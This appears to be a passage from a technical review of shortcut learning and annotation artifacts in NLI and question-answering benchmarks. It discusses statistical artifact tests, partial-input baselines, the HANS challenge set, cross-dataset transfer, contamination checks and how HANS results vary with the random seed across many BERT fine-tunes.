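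People who create data rarely meet this standard. As a simple model of their bias, Gardner and colleagues imagine someone drawing reviews from an unbiased pool, half positive and half negative. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", the person throws it back with probability *r* and draws again. Among the collected reviews with "amazing", the share of positive ones is then

1 ÷ (2 − *r*).

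With no bias, the share is 50%. If the person rejects one in five, it is about 56%. Collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the share at about 56% and makes it less likely that the skew is due to chance.

The test for an artifact compares the skew with what chance would produce:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) ÷ √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ the share expected without bias. The bottom line is the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in *p*. Suppose a word occurs 900 times in a dataset with three balanced labels, and 45% of the occurrences have the label "contradiction". Then

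*z* = (0.45 − 0.333) ÷ √(0.333 × 0.667 ÷ 900) = 0.117 ÷ 0.0157 ≈ 7.4.

The label occurs with the word 405 times instead of the expected 300, and chance would typically shift the count by about 14. SNLI has some 28,000 different words, so a few will look skewed by chance. Gardner and colleagues allowed for this by dividing a 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. The word in the example is well above it. If the word occurred only 90 times, with the same 45%, *z* would be 2.3 and the word would not count as an artifact.

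*z* measures the strength of the evidence for a skew, and even a small skew can produce a large *z*. A word that occurs 90,000 times would exceed the threshold with a share of only 34.2%. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest *z* for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment". Ranking words by share alone would miss such words.

To test whether these words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The high-*z* words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues accept that the model may treat the same words differently in real sentences.

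The standard is also open to dispute, because some skews reflect the language and not the annotators. Gardner and colleagues' test can detect a skew, but a person has to decide whether it is part of the phenomenon. They applied the test to phrases like "ate spaghetti with forks", where a parser must decide whether "with forks" modifies the verb or the noun. After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always modifies the noun, but they don't count this as an artifact because English grammar nearly determines the answer. Likewise, "animal" is a cue for entailment in SNLI partly because every dog is an animal.

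### Does the model use the cue?

A successful hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model could have ignored the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined whether RoBERTa did so. RoBERTa scored 70% when trained on SNLI hypotheses alone and 91% when trained on full pairs. They chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, then rewrote the premises by hand so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same.

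For example, one hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis contradicted it. The new premise put her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed from it. A model that relied wholly on the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises and get the new one wrong.

On 300 such SNLI items, the RoBERTa trained on full pairs was right about 73% of the time. Its accuracy was 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment and between 76% and 90% for the other five kinds of change. The model clearly used the premise, so the title is fair in that sense. But the hypothesis may have influenced some of its errors, and Srikanth and Rudinger say that it overcame the artifacts in many cases but not all. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with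 Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets, and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on one part, depending on the task and the data.

Deleting the premise only at test time is less informative. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all trained on full MNLI pairs, fell to about 35% accuracy without the premise, roughly what they would get by always choosing the most common label. One older type of network still scored 45%. The paper presents the low scores as a sign that the newer models were not exploiting artifacts. But these models may have defaulted to one label because their training data had no pairs without a premise.

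Another approach is to look for the shortcut inside the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for interpreting a network's internal workings could find shortcuts without new test items. They concede that current methods often give explanations that don't hold for other kinds of input.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

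If a hypothesis-only model scores no better than chance, the dataset may still contain an artifact. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, prove this with an artificial dataset. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
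|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, a model that sees both code words can memorise the table and score 100%, while a model that sees only one can only guess. The *z* test would not detect this either, because each code word occurs equally often with every label.

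Real datasets also have cues that depend on both sentences. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could exploit this word overlap, but no hypothesis-only baseline could detect it.

Feng and colleagues looked for such cues by giving a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". The model now answered "contradiction", probably because children with cameras in the training premises were often smiling. A person might make the same guess, but it would be based on what photos typically show rather than on an inference from the premise.

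### Baselines for 36 phenomena

In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) collected datasets for 36 phenomena, ranging from negation and verb alternations to commonsense reasoning, and put them into NLI format. They took a RoBERTa model that others had already trained on several large NLI datasets, fine-tuned it on up to 1,000 examples per label for each phenomenon, and compared it with a hypothesis-only baseline.

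Both models scored high on about a third of the phenomena. The full model may have learned these, but its high scores are weak evidence that it did. On 31%, the full model scored high and the baseline scored low, so the full model's success can't have come from the hypothesis alone. On the remaining 36%, the full model did not significantly outperform the baseline. Most of these phenomena involved complex reasoning, such as deduction.

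For syntactic alternations, the baseline even outperformed the full model. A dataset presented as a test of a specific linguistic phenomenon can therefore be as easy to exploit as a general one.

Chen and Gao also split each dataset into simple and hard items, according to how much the input helped a model predict the label. A model trained on the simple items about relations between things scored 83% on other simple items but only 38% on hard ones. Performance carried over between the simple and hard items for 22% of the phenomena and did not for 58%.

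### Shortcuts in tests of recent models

Many tests of large language models use multiple-choice questions. The natural partial-input baseline for these tests is a model given the answer choices without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the choices alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four choices per question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices, it scored 41%, while guessing would score 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong answers for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong answers are easier to tell apart from the right ones.

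Efforts to repair tests have had mixed success. Other researchers had filtered HellaSwag, a commonsense test, to reduce flaws of this kind, creating GoldenSwag. The fine-tuned model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original. The filter had lowered the scores of models prompted with the choices but not fine-tuned, but it left patterns that a model could learn through fine-tuning.

This difference matters because researchers usually test large language models by prompting, without fine-tuning them on the benchmark. When Chandak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B with the MMLU-Pro choices but not the questions, and did no fine-tuning, it scored 23%. They also note that a model that sees the question as well might not use such cues. They propose withholding the choices, letting the model write its own answer, and having a second model compare that answer with the correct one.

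Stronger models can do well on multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, by reasoning about the choices rather than relying on shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve large language models only the choices. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Balepur and colleagues then read samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking the number that looked "messiest", but more often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When they inferred a question on ARC, it matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.

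Inferring a question from its answer choices takes knowledge that the test is meant to measure, so a high score from the choices alone does not by itself make an item bad. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some questions in training. *BenchMarker* (2026) applies their distinction by flagging items that language models answer correctly from the choices alone while inferring a different question.

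The same problem has appeared in tests where a model reads the record of an AI agent's failed task and must identify the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the tasks in one benchmark, tau-bench, confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, the official answer is set by convention and is usually the step where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step is almost always right. When the researchers scored only the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position performed close to chance.

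*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether the models that judge these records follow such cues. It moves one cue within a record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in a model's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy after the edit, because a model that depends on a cue may answer wrongly when the cue moves, even if its answer doesn't follow the cue to its new position.

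## What happens when a model trained on one dataset is tested on another?

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set for one family of shortcuts, in which a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built it around three versions of this rule, which they called heuristics. Each gives the wrong answer on the pair shown here:

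| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

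The heuristics are nested, since every constituent is an unbroken stretch of the premise and every such stretch consists of the premise's words.

A model trained on MNLI has little to gain from avoiding heuristics such as lexical overlap. In the training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs on which the lexical overlap heuristic gives the right answer and only 261 on which it gives the wrong one. For the constituent heuristic, the counts were 1,004 and 58. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation in the premise only, as with the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else. Counterexamples are also hard to produce automatically. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a program that rewrote MNLI pairs, in some cases with instructions to increase word overlap. At most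 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs with full overlap.

McCoy and colleagues therefore generated their pairs from templates. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, making 30 templates. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000.

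They also tried to rule out other reasons for success or failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". When an item depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MNLI's training data.

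HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" may or may not be true, so "neutral" seems right. But the premise also hints that the hypothesis is false, and some annotators would choose "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues counted both answers as non-entailment. They got similar results when they instead merged "neutral" and "contradiction" before training.

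### Why accuracy has to be split by label

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. One (DA) ignores word order, one (ESIM) reads words in sequence, and one (SPINN) combines phrases according to a parse tree. The fourth was BERT. These are their accuracies in per cent, with the HANS figures averaged over the three heuristics:

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS overall |
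|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 2 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 6 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 12 | 55 |

The first three models were highly consistent, and nearly all their errors were on HANS pairs where the heuristics fail. Their overall scores in the last column are still close to chance, because half of the pairs are entailed and a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

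If a paper gives only the overall accuracy *a* and the share *s* of pairs that a model labelled "entailment", the two halves can still be worked out:

accuracy on entailed pairs = *a* + *s* − 0.5

accuracy on non-entailed pairs = *a* − *s* + 0.5

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, report that their fine-tuned BERT models scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. This implies accuracy of about 97% on the entailed half and 7% on the non-entailed half. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for BERT, with 52.4% accuracy overall but 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailed pairs for the three heuristics HANS tests.

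In the original experiment, BERT got 39% right on pairs such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists". It got none right on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", though this second figure varies a great deal between runs.

Human scores on HANS help show whether the test was simply too hard. Three linguists unfamiliar with HANS scored 97% on a sample. McCoy and colleagues also tested crowd workers, excluding more than half of them for failing control questions, and the rest scored 76%. These workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the heuristics are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

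BERT also failed outside these templates. McCoy and colleagues tested it on comparisons written by other researchers, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. For example, the premise might say that the cat is not nastier than the dog, and the hypothesis that the dog is not nastier than the cat. BERT got every entailed pair right, but only 28% of the short non-entailed pairs and 26% of the long ones. It showed the same failure on both datasets, even though their vocabulary and constructions differ.

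The same pre-trained BERT had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require a model to find the subject, so this result does not mean that it had no information about subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned from the MNLI examples how that information relates to entailment.

### Transfer between ordinary NLI datasets

HANS consists largely of sentences that rarely occur in ordinary text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models across NLI Benchmarks*, used ordinary datasets instead. They trained six kinds of model on SNLI, on MNLI and on both together, then tested each model on data from a corpus it had not been trained on. One test corpus was SICK, about 10,000 sentence pairs derived by rule from photo and video captions.

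Accuracy fell in every case, by between 3.6 and 33.7 points and by 24.9 on average. But Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured each drop from the model's score on its own corpus. As with the photograph collections, it is fairer to compare models on the same test, and the published results allow this for SNLI and MNLI:

| Model | MNLI score after training on SNLI | After training on MNLI | Gap | SNLI score after training on MNLI | After training on SNLI | Gap |
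|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 55.7 | 73.1 | 17.4 | 63.8 | 86.1 | 22.3 |
| HBMP | 56.3 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 21.3 |
| ESIM | 59.2 | 76.8 | 17.6 | 66.4 | 88.0 | 21.6 |
| KIM | 61.7 | 77.3 | 15.6 | 68.5 | 88.6 | 20.1 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 64.2 | 80.2 | 16.0 | 69.1 | 88.6 | 19.5 |
| BERT | 75.5 | 84.0 | 8.5 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 10.0 |

The fairer comparison changes one of their conclusions. By their measure, BERT lost 14.9 points when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI but only 3.6 in the other direction, which they took as a sign that training on several genres helps. In the table, however, all six models have a larger gap when trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI. BERT's drop was only 3.6 points because SNLI is an easier test.

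Their main finding holds. Every model scored 8.5 to 22.3 points lower than its counterpart trained on the target corpus. BERT's gaps were about half as large as the others', so its pre-training probably helped. ELMo, an earlier pre-trained language model, made much less difference.

On SICK, the scores ranged from 47.9% to 59.1%. The hypothesis-only experiments showed that always giving SICK's most common label scores about 57%, and almost none of the models beat that. Training on SNLI and MNLI together hardly helped. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not train any model on SICK because it is small, so there is no score from a SICK-trained model to compare these with.

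### Transfer between question-answering datasets

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each of five datasets and tested each model on all five. In each dataset, the model must find the answer to a question in a document or recognise that the document does not contain one.

The questions came about in different ways. For SQuAD 2.0, crowd workers wrote them about a Wikipedia paragraph. Quiz enthusiasts wrote TriviaQA's, and Natural Questions uses real Google searches. QuAC's come from conversations in which one worker questioned another about an article. For NewsQA, the writers saw only a news story's headline and summary. These are the F1 scores:

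| Fine-tuned on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

Each column compares the models on the same questions, and the model trained on that dataset always leads, by 12 to 25 points. The rows are less informative because they compare scores on different questions. For example, the QuAC model scored higher on SQuAD than on QuAC, even though it was 36 points behind the SQuAD model there. QuAC scores are low partly because Sen and Saffari removed the earlier turns of each conversation, which some questions depend on.

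Models may succeed on unfamiliar datasets partly through shortcuts that work in all of them. Sen and Saffari found that more of the models answered a question correctly when it shared more words with the document. On questions without an answer, however, high overlap went with more wrong answers. They also wrote a simple program that returned the first person's name for a "who" question, the first date for a "when" question, and so on. It scored 30.0 on SQuAD, 17.2 on QuAC and 11.3 on NewsQA. The models trained on other datasets scored only slightly higher than this program on QuAC, between 20 and 22, and the TriviaQA model did worse than the program on NewsQA. A moderate score on a second dataset is therefore weak evidence of reading comprehension.

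### How much of the drop comes from the datasets?

Differences in labelling between corpora are a serious objection to the SICK results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at a sample of errors and concluded that "contradiction" has a narrower meaning in SICK, closer to logical contradiction. In SNLI, two sentences tend to count as contradictory if they describe different situations.

In one SICK pair, for example, the premise describes a child running over fallen leaves, and the hypothesis describes a child lying on a leaf-covered road. The label is "neutral", presumably because the sentences could be about different children. BERT, trained on SNLI, predicted "contradiction", as SNLI's convention would suggest. SICK's labels are not entirely consistent on this point. In another pair, one sentence describes a blond child going down a slide and the other describes a dark-haired child doing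 so, and the label is "contradiction".

The difference in conventions does not explain other errors. BERT answered "neutral" for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which conflict under either convention. It also answered "contradiction" when the premise described a man being knocked off a horse and the hypothesis described someone falling off one. The published examples are too few to estimate how many errors are of each kind. Merging "neutral" and "contradiction", as in HANS, would have removed much of the uncertainty, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report only three-label accuracy. The SICK scores are therefore poor evidence about what the models had learned.

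The gaps between SNLI and MNLI are more reliable evidence because the two corpora used nearly the same instructions and definitions, but their interpretation is still open. A model trained on the target corpus can exploit that corpus's artifacts, which a model trained elsewhere may not have learned. Part of each gap of 8.5 to 22.3 points may therefore reflect this advantage rather than a difference in how well the two models draw inferences.

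Wrong or debatable labels also limit how high any model can score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues found 526 items (5.4%) in MNLI's development set whose labels none of their 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT predicted. In one, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis attributes the figure to a report. The premise mentions no report, but the label is "entailment". If all 526 labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 94.6%. But many of the labels are right and BERT is wrong, as in an item where someone nods in the premise and shakes their head in the hypothesis.

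For stronger models, a larger share of apparent errors comes from the labels. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI items where the answer from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B differed from the label, and found some ambiguity in every one. On one item, 31 of 100 annotators gave the same answer as the model. Small differences between strong models on MNLI may therefore mostly reflect how they resolve ambiguous items.

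Label errors do not easily explain the transfer gaps, because they lower every model's score on the same test. They also cannot explain why BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 12% on the non-entailed half of HANS. HANS labels follow from the templates, linguists agreed with 97% of them, and they do not distinguish "neutral" from "contradiction". BERT failed on simple sentences such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" as well as on awkward ones such as "The senators paid in the office danced", a kind that people also misread.

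Researchers can avoid differences between corpora by making small changes to existing items. *MERGE* (2025) replaces individual expressions in NLI items and counts an item as correct only if a model also gets enough of its variants right. Both fine-tuned NLI models and large language models generalised poorly on this test. The scoring is stricter than ordinary accuracy, so the results are not directly comparable with the drops above.

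### Recent models on HANS

Larger models do better than BERT, but they can still rely on the overlap shortcut after fine-tuning on MNLI. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two open models on part of MNLI. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0% on MNLI's matched half and 69.6% on HANS, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8% and 72.2%. Both were right on more than 99% of the entailed HANS pairs. On the non-entailed pairs, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, far above BERT's 12% but below chance.

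Gao and colleagues then added a training signal based on written descriptions of the rule to follow and the rule to avoid. This raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%, so even explicit guidance solved only a small part of the problem.

Whether a model appears to generalise can depend on the choice of second dataset. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. Guessing would score 50% on each. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, another dataset of sentence pairs with high word overlap. The largest OLMo2 model averaged 84.1%, 66.7% and 69.6% on the same three datasets. A researcher who tested only on MNLI would have rated the two models about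 equally.

Such a small training set may still be a fair basis for judging a model. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tested fine-tuned models on 19 datasets related to NLI and found that training on up to 128 examples worked about as well as training on a full dataset, or better. The choice of training dataset mattered more than the method for selecting examples from it.

Prompted models avoid the step in which fine-tuning on MNLI can teach the shortcut. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an instruction but no examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. They cite a HANS score of 75% for the older ChatGPT-3.5. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 82% should not be taken as the current limit. The wording of the prompt also matters, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured only 81.5% for GPT-4o on MNLI in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*

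Even a real improvement on HANS can come from a greater tendency to reject entailment. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which led the model to reject entailment more often, and this happened to help on HANS. A model biased towards "non-entailment" would score well on the half of HANS where BERT failed, so researchers have to report results on the entailed half as well.

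*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) introduced Shortcut Suite, a successor to HANS that covers the same three heuristics along with shortcuts based on negation, position and style. The paper reports that large language models still used shortcuts when the prompt included a few worked examples, and suggests that having the models reason step by step may work better.

### Have the models already seen the test items?

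HANS, SNLI and MNLI have been public for years, and language models learn from huge collections of web text. A model's pre-training data may have included the test items, which researchers call contamination, so a high score could reflect memorization.

Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so they could search the training text. They marked every test item that shared a sequence of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with that text, then checked whether the marked items raised the score. They found almost no matches for HANS. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI matched, probably because the premises come from public texts, but the matches did not raise accuracy.

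The evidence is weaker than it looks. The smaller model never scored above chance on HANS, SNLI or MNLI, so there was no gain to measure. Many HANS sentences are also shorter than eight words, and the search could have missed a copy that separated the premises from the hypotheses.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* approaches the question from the other side, by damaging the items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

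share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy on full pairs − chance)

Chance accuracy with three labels is 33.3%, so a model that scores 89% on full pairs and keeps 70% of its advantage over chance still gets about 72% right without any nouns. On MNLI, the models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

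Familiarity with the premises cannot explain the models' better results on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of one of the model families they tested, and found 21% of MNLI's premises but more than 70% of those in ANLI's first two rounds. Within each dataset, they also compared the models' results on items whose premises they had found with results on the rest. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

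They then created items that no model could have seen, from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the test wrote the hypotheses. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others avoided known giveaways such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels, usually one volunteer per item. All eight tested models scored between 93% and 100% on the complete pairs.

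Without nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their advantage on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on the items without giveaways. When only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not", they kept 42% to 59% on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. Cues in words like "not" can explain this reversal, but memory cannot, because the items were new. However, the hypotheses without giveaways were also longer, so the two sets differed in more than their cues.

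The high scores on complete pairs are good evidence that these models can draw simple inferences when the hypothesis alone does not reveal the label. But the new items were not designed to stop models from relying on word overlap between premise and hypothesis, so a model could do well on them and still fail the non-entailed half of HANS.

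## How much do the results depend on the random seed?

The first HANS results for BERT came from a single fine-tuned copy. Another copy, trained on the same MNLI examples in a different order, might have scored higher or lower. If scores vary widely between copies, a poor score may reflect an unlucky run, and whether BERT scores higher than another architecture may depend on the seeds.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues measured the difference. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI for three passes through the data each. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the examples. They then tested each copy on the matched half of MNLI's development set, which was not used in training, and on HANS.

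### Nearly equal on MNLI, far apart on HANS

On MNLI, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. Two models with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on only about 72%, so the copies shared most of their mistakes. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 items, and all 100 were wrong on 526. On the remaining 28%, some copies were right and others wrong, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall scores.

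HANS has six categories, one entailed and one non-entailed for each of its three heuristics. The copies scored similarly on five of them. On the entailed pairs, where the heuristics give the right answer, every copy scored at least 93%. On the non-entailed pairs, scores ranged from 1% to 14% for the subsequence heuristic and from 3% to 24% for the constituent heuristic.

The exception was the non-entailed lexical overlap category, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about two thirds of the copies were between 16% and 40%. The category contains five constructions, with these results in per cent:

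| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
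| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The pairs in the first row test whether a model distinguishes subjects from objects. The copy of BERT in the original HANS paper got none of them right, which now looks like a result from the bottom of the range. The paper's more general conclusion holds up better, since no seed produced a BERT that had overcome the lexical overlap heuristic. Even the best of the 100 copies scored only 55% on the category as a whole, where guessing would give 50%.

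The copies hardly varied on the passive sentences in the last row. Every copy got at least 99% of the entailed cases right, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists", but none got more than 4% of the non-entailed cases right. The copies evidently answered "entailment" almost every time, whichever noun was the subject of the hypothesis. This failure recurred in all 100 runs, so it was not due to the seed, and one run would have been enough to find it.

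A category's average can also stay fairly stable while one of its constructions varies widely. The constituent category varied fairly little as a whole, but one of its five constructions ranged from 14% to 70%. In that construction, the premise has a clause introduced by a word such as "unless", as in "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", and the hypothesis asserts that clause ("The senators ran"). Of the three other constructions with published ranges, two never rose above 3%, which kept the average low and steady.

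### Precursors on artificial tasks

McCoy and colleagues describe three experiments from 2018 that had already found this kind of variation in small networks trained on invented tasks. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian, in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols with other symbols. Every copy scored above 99% on new items drawn the same way as the training data. On items drawn differently, accuracy ranged from almost 0% to over 90% in the most variable case.

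In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 5,000 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, to apply lookup tables. Each table pairs every possible input with an output. They tested whether networks that had learned the individual tables could combine them in new ways. A small number could, but most could not. With only five or ten runs, the researchers might well have missed the successful networks and concluded that the architecture could not do the task.

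In the third experiment, *Revisiting the Poverty of the Stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on data that fitted two different rules equally well. In some types every copy followed the same rule, while in others some copies followed mainly one rule and some mainly the other.

In all three experiments, the researchers deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training data, so ordinary data might not have produced such differences. The BERT experiment removed that doubt, because nobody designed MNLI to be ambiguous. Its results also varied widely even though almost all of the starting weights were the same across runs.

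### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new architecture does better than BERT on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. Both have a standard deviation of *s* points between runs, and the researcher trains *n* copies of each. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*). By the usual 5% criterion, a difference counts as reliable if it is more than 1.96 times as large:

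smallest reliable difference = 1.96 × *s* × √(2 ÷ *n*)

With *s* = 12 and one run of each architecture, the threshold is 1.96 × 12 × 1.414 = 33 points. The new architecture would have to score at least 61% against BERT's average of 28% before the researcher could rule out luck. With ten runs of each, the threshold falls to about 10 points.

Even a real difference of that size would go undetected about half the time, since the observed difference would fall below the threshold as often as above it. The last column of this table gives the true difference that a researcher would detect in 80% of attempts:

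| Runs of each architecture | Smallest reliable difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 points | 48 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 25 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 3 points | 5 points |

The calculation assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed and that the researcher already knows *s*. A researcher with only one run has to take *s* from another experiment, because a single run provides no information about it. Estimating *s* from ten runs of each architecture raises the threshold from 10.5 to 11.3 points.

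On MNLI, the same arithmetic gives a very different result. A hundred draws from a normal distribution typically span about five standard deviations, so the range of 1.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 0.24. One run of each architecture is enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 points. Researchers who are used to comparing single runs on ordinary test sets can therefore mistake seed variation for a real difference between architectures when they do the same on a challenge set.

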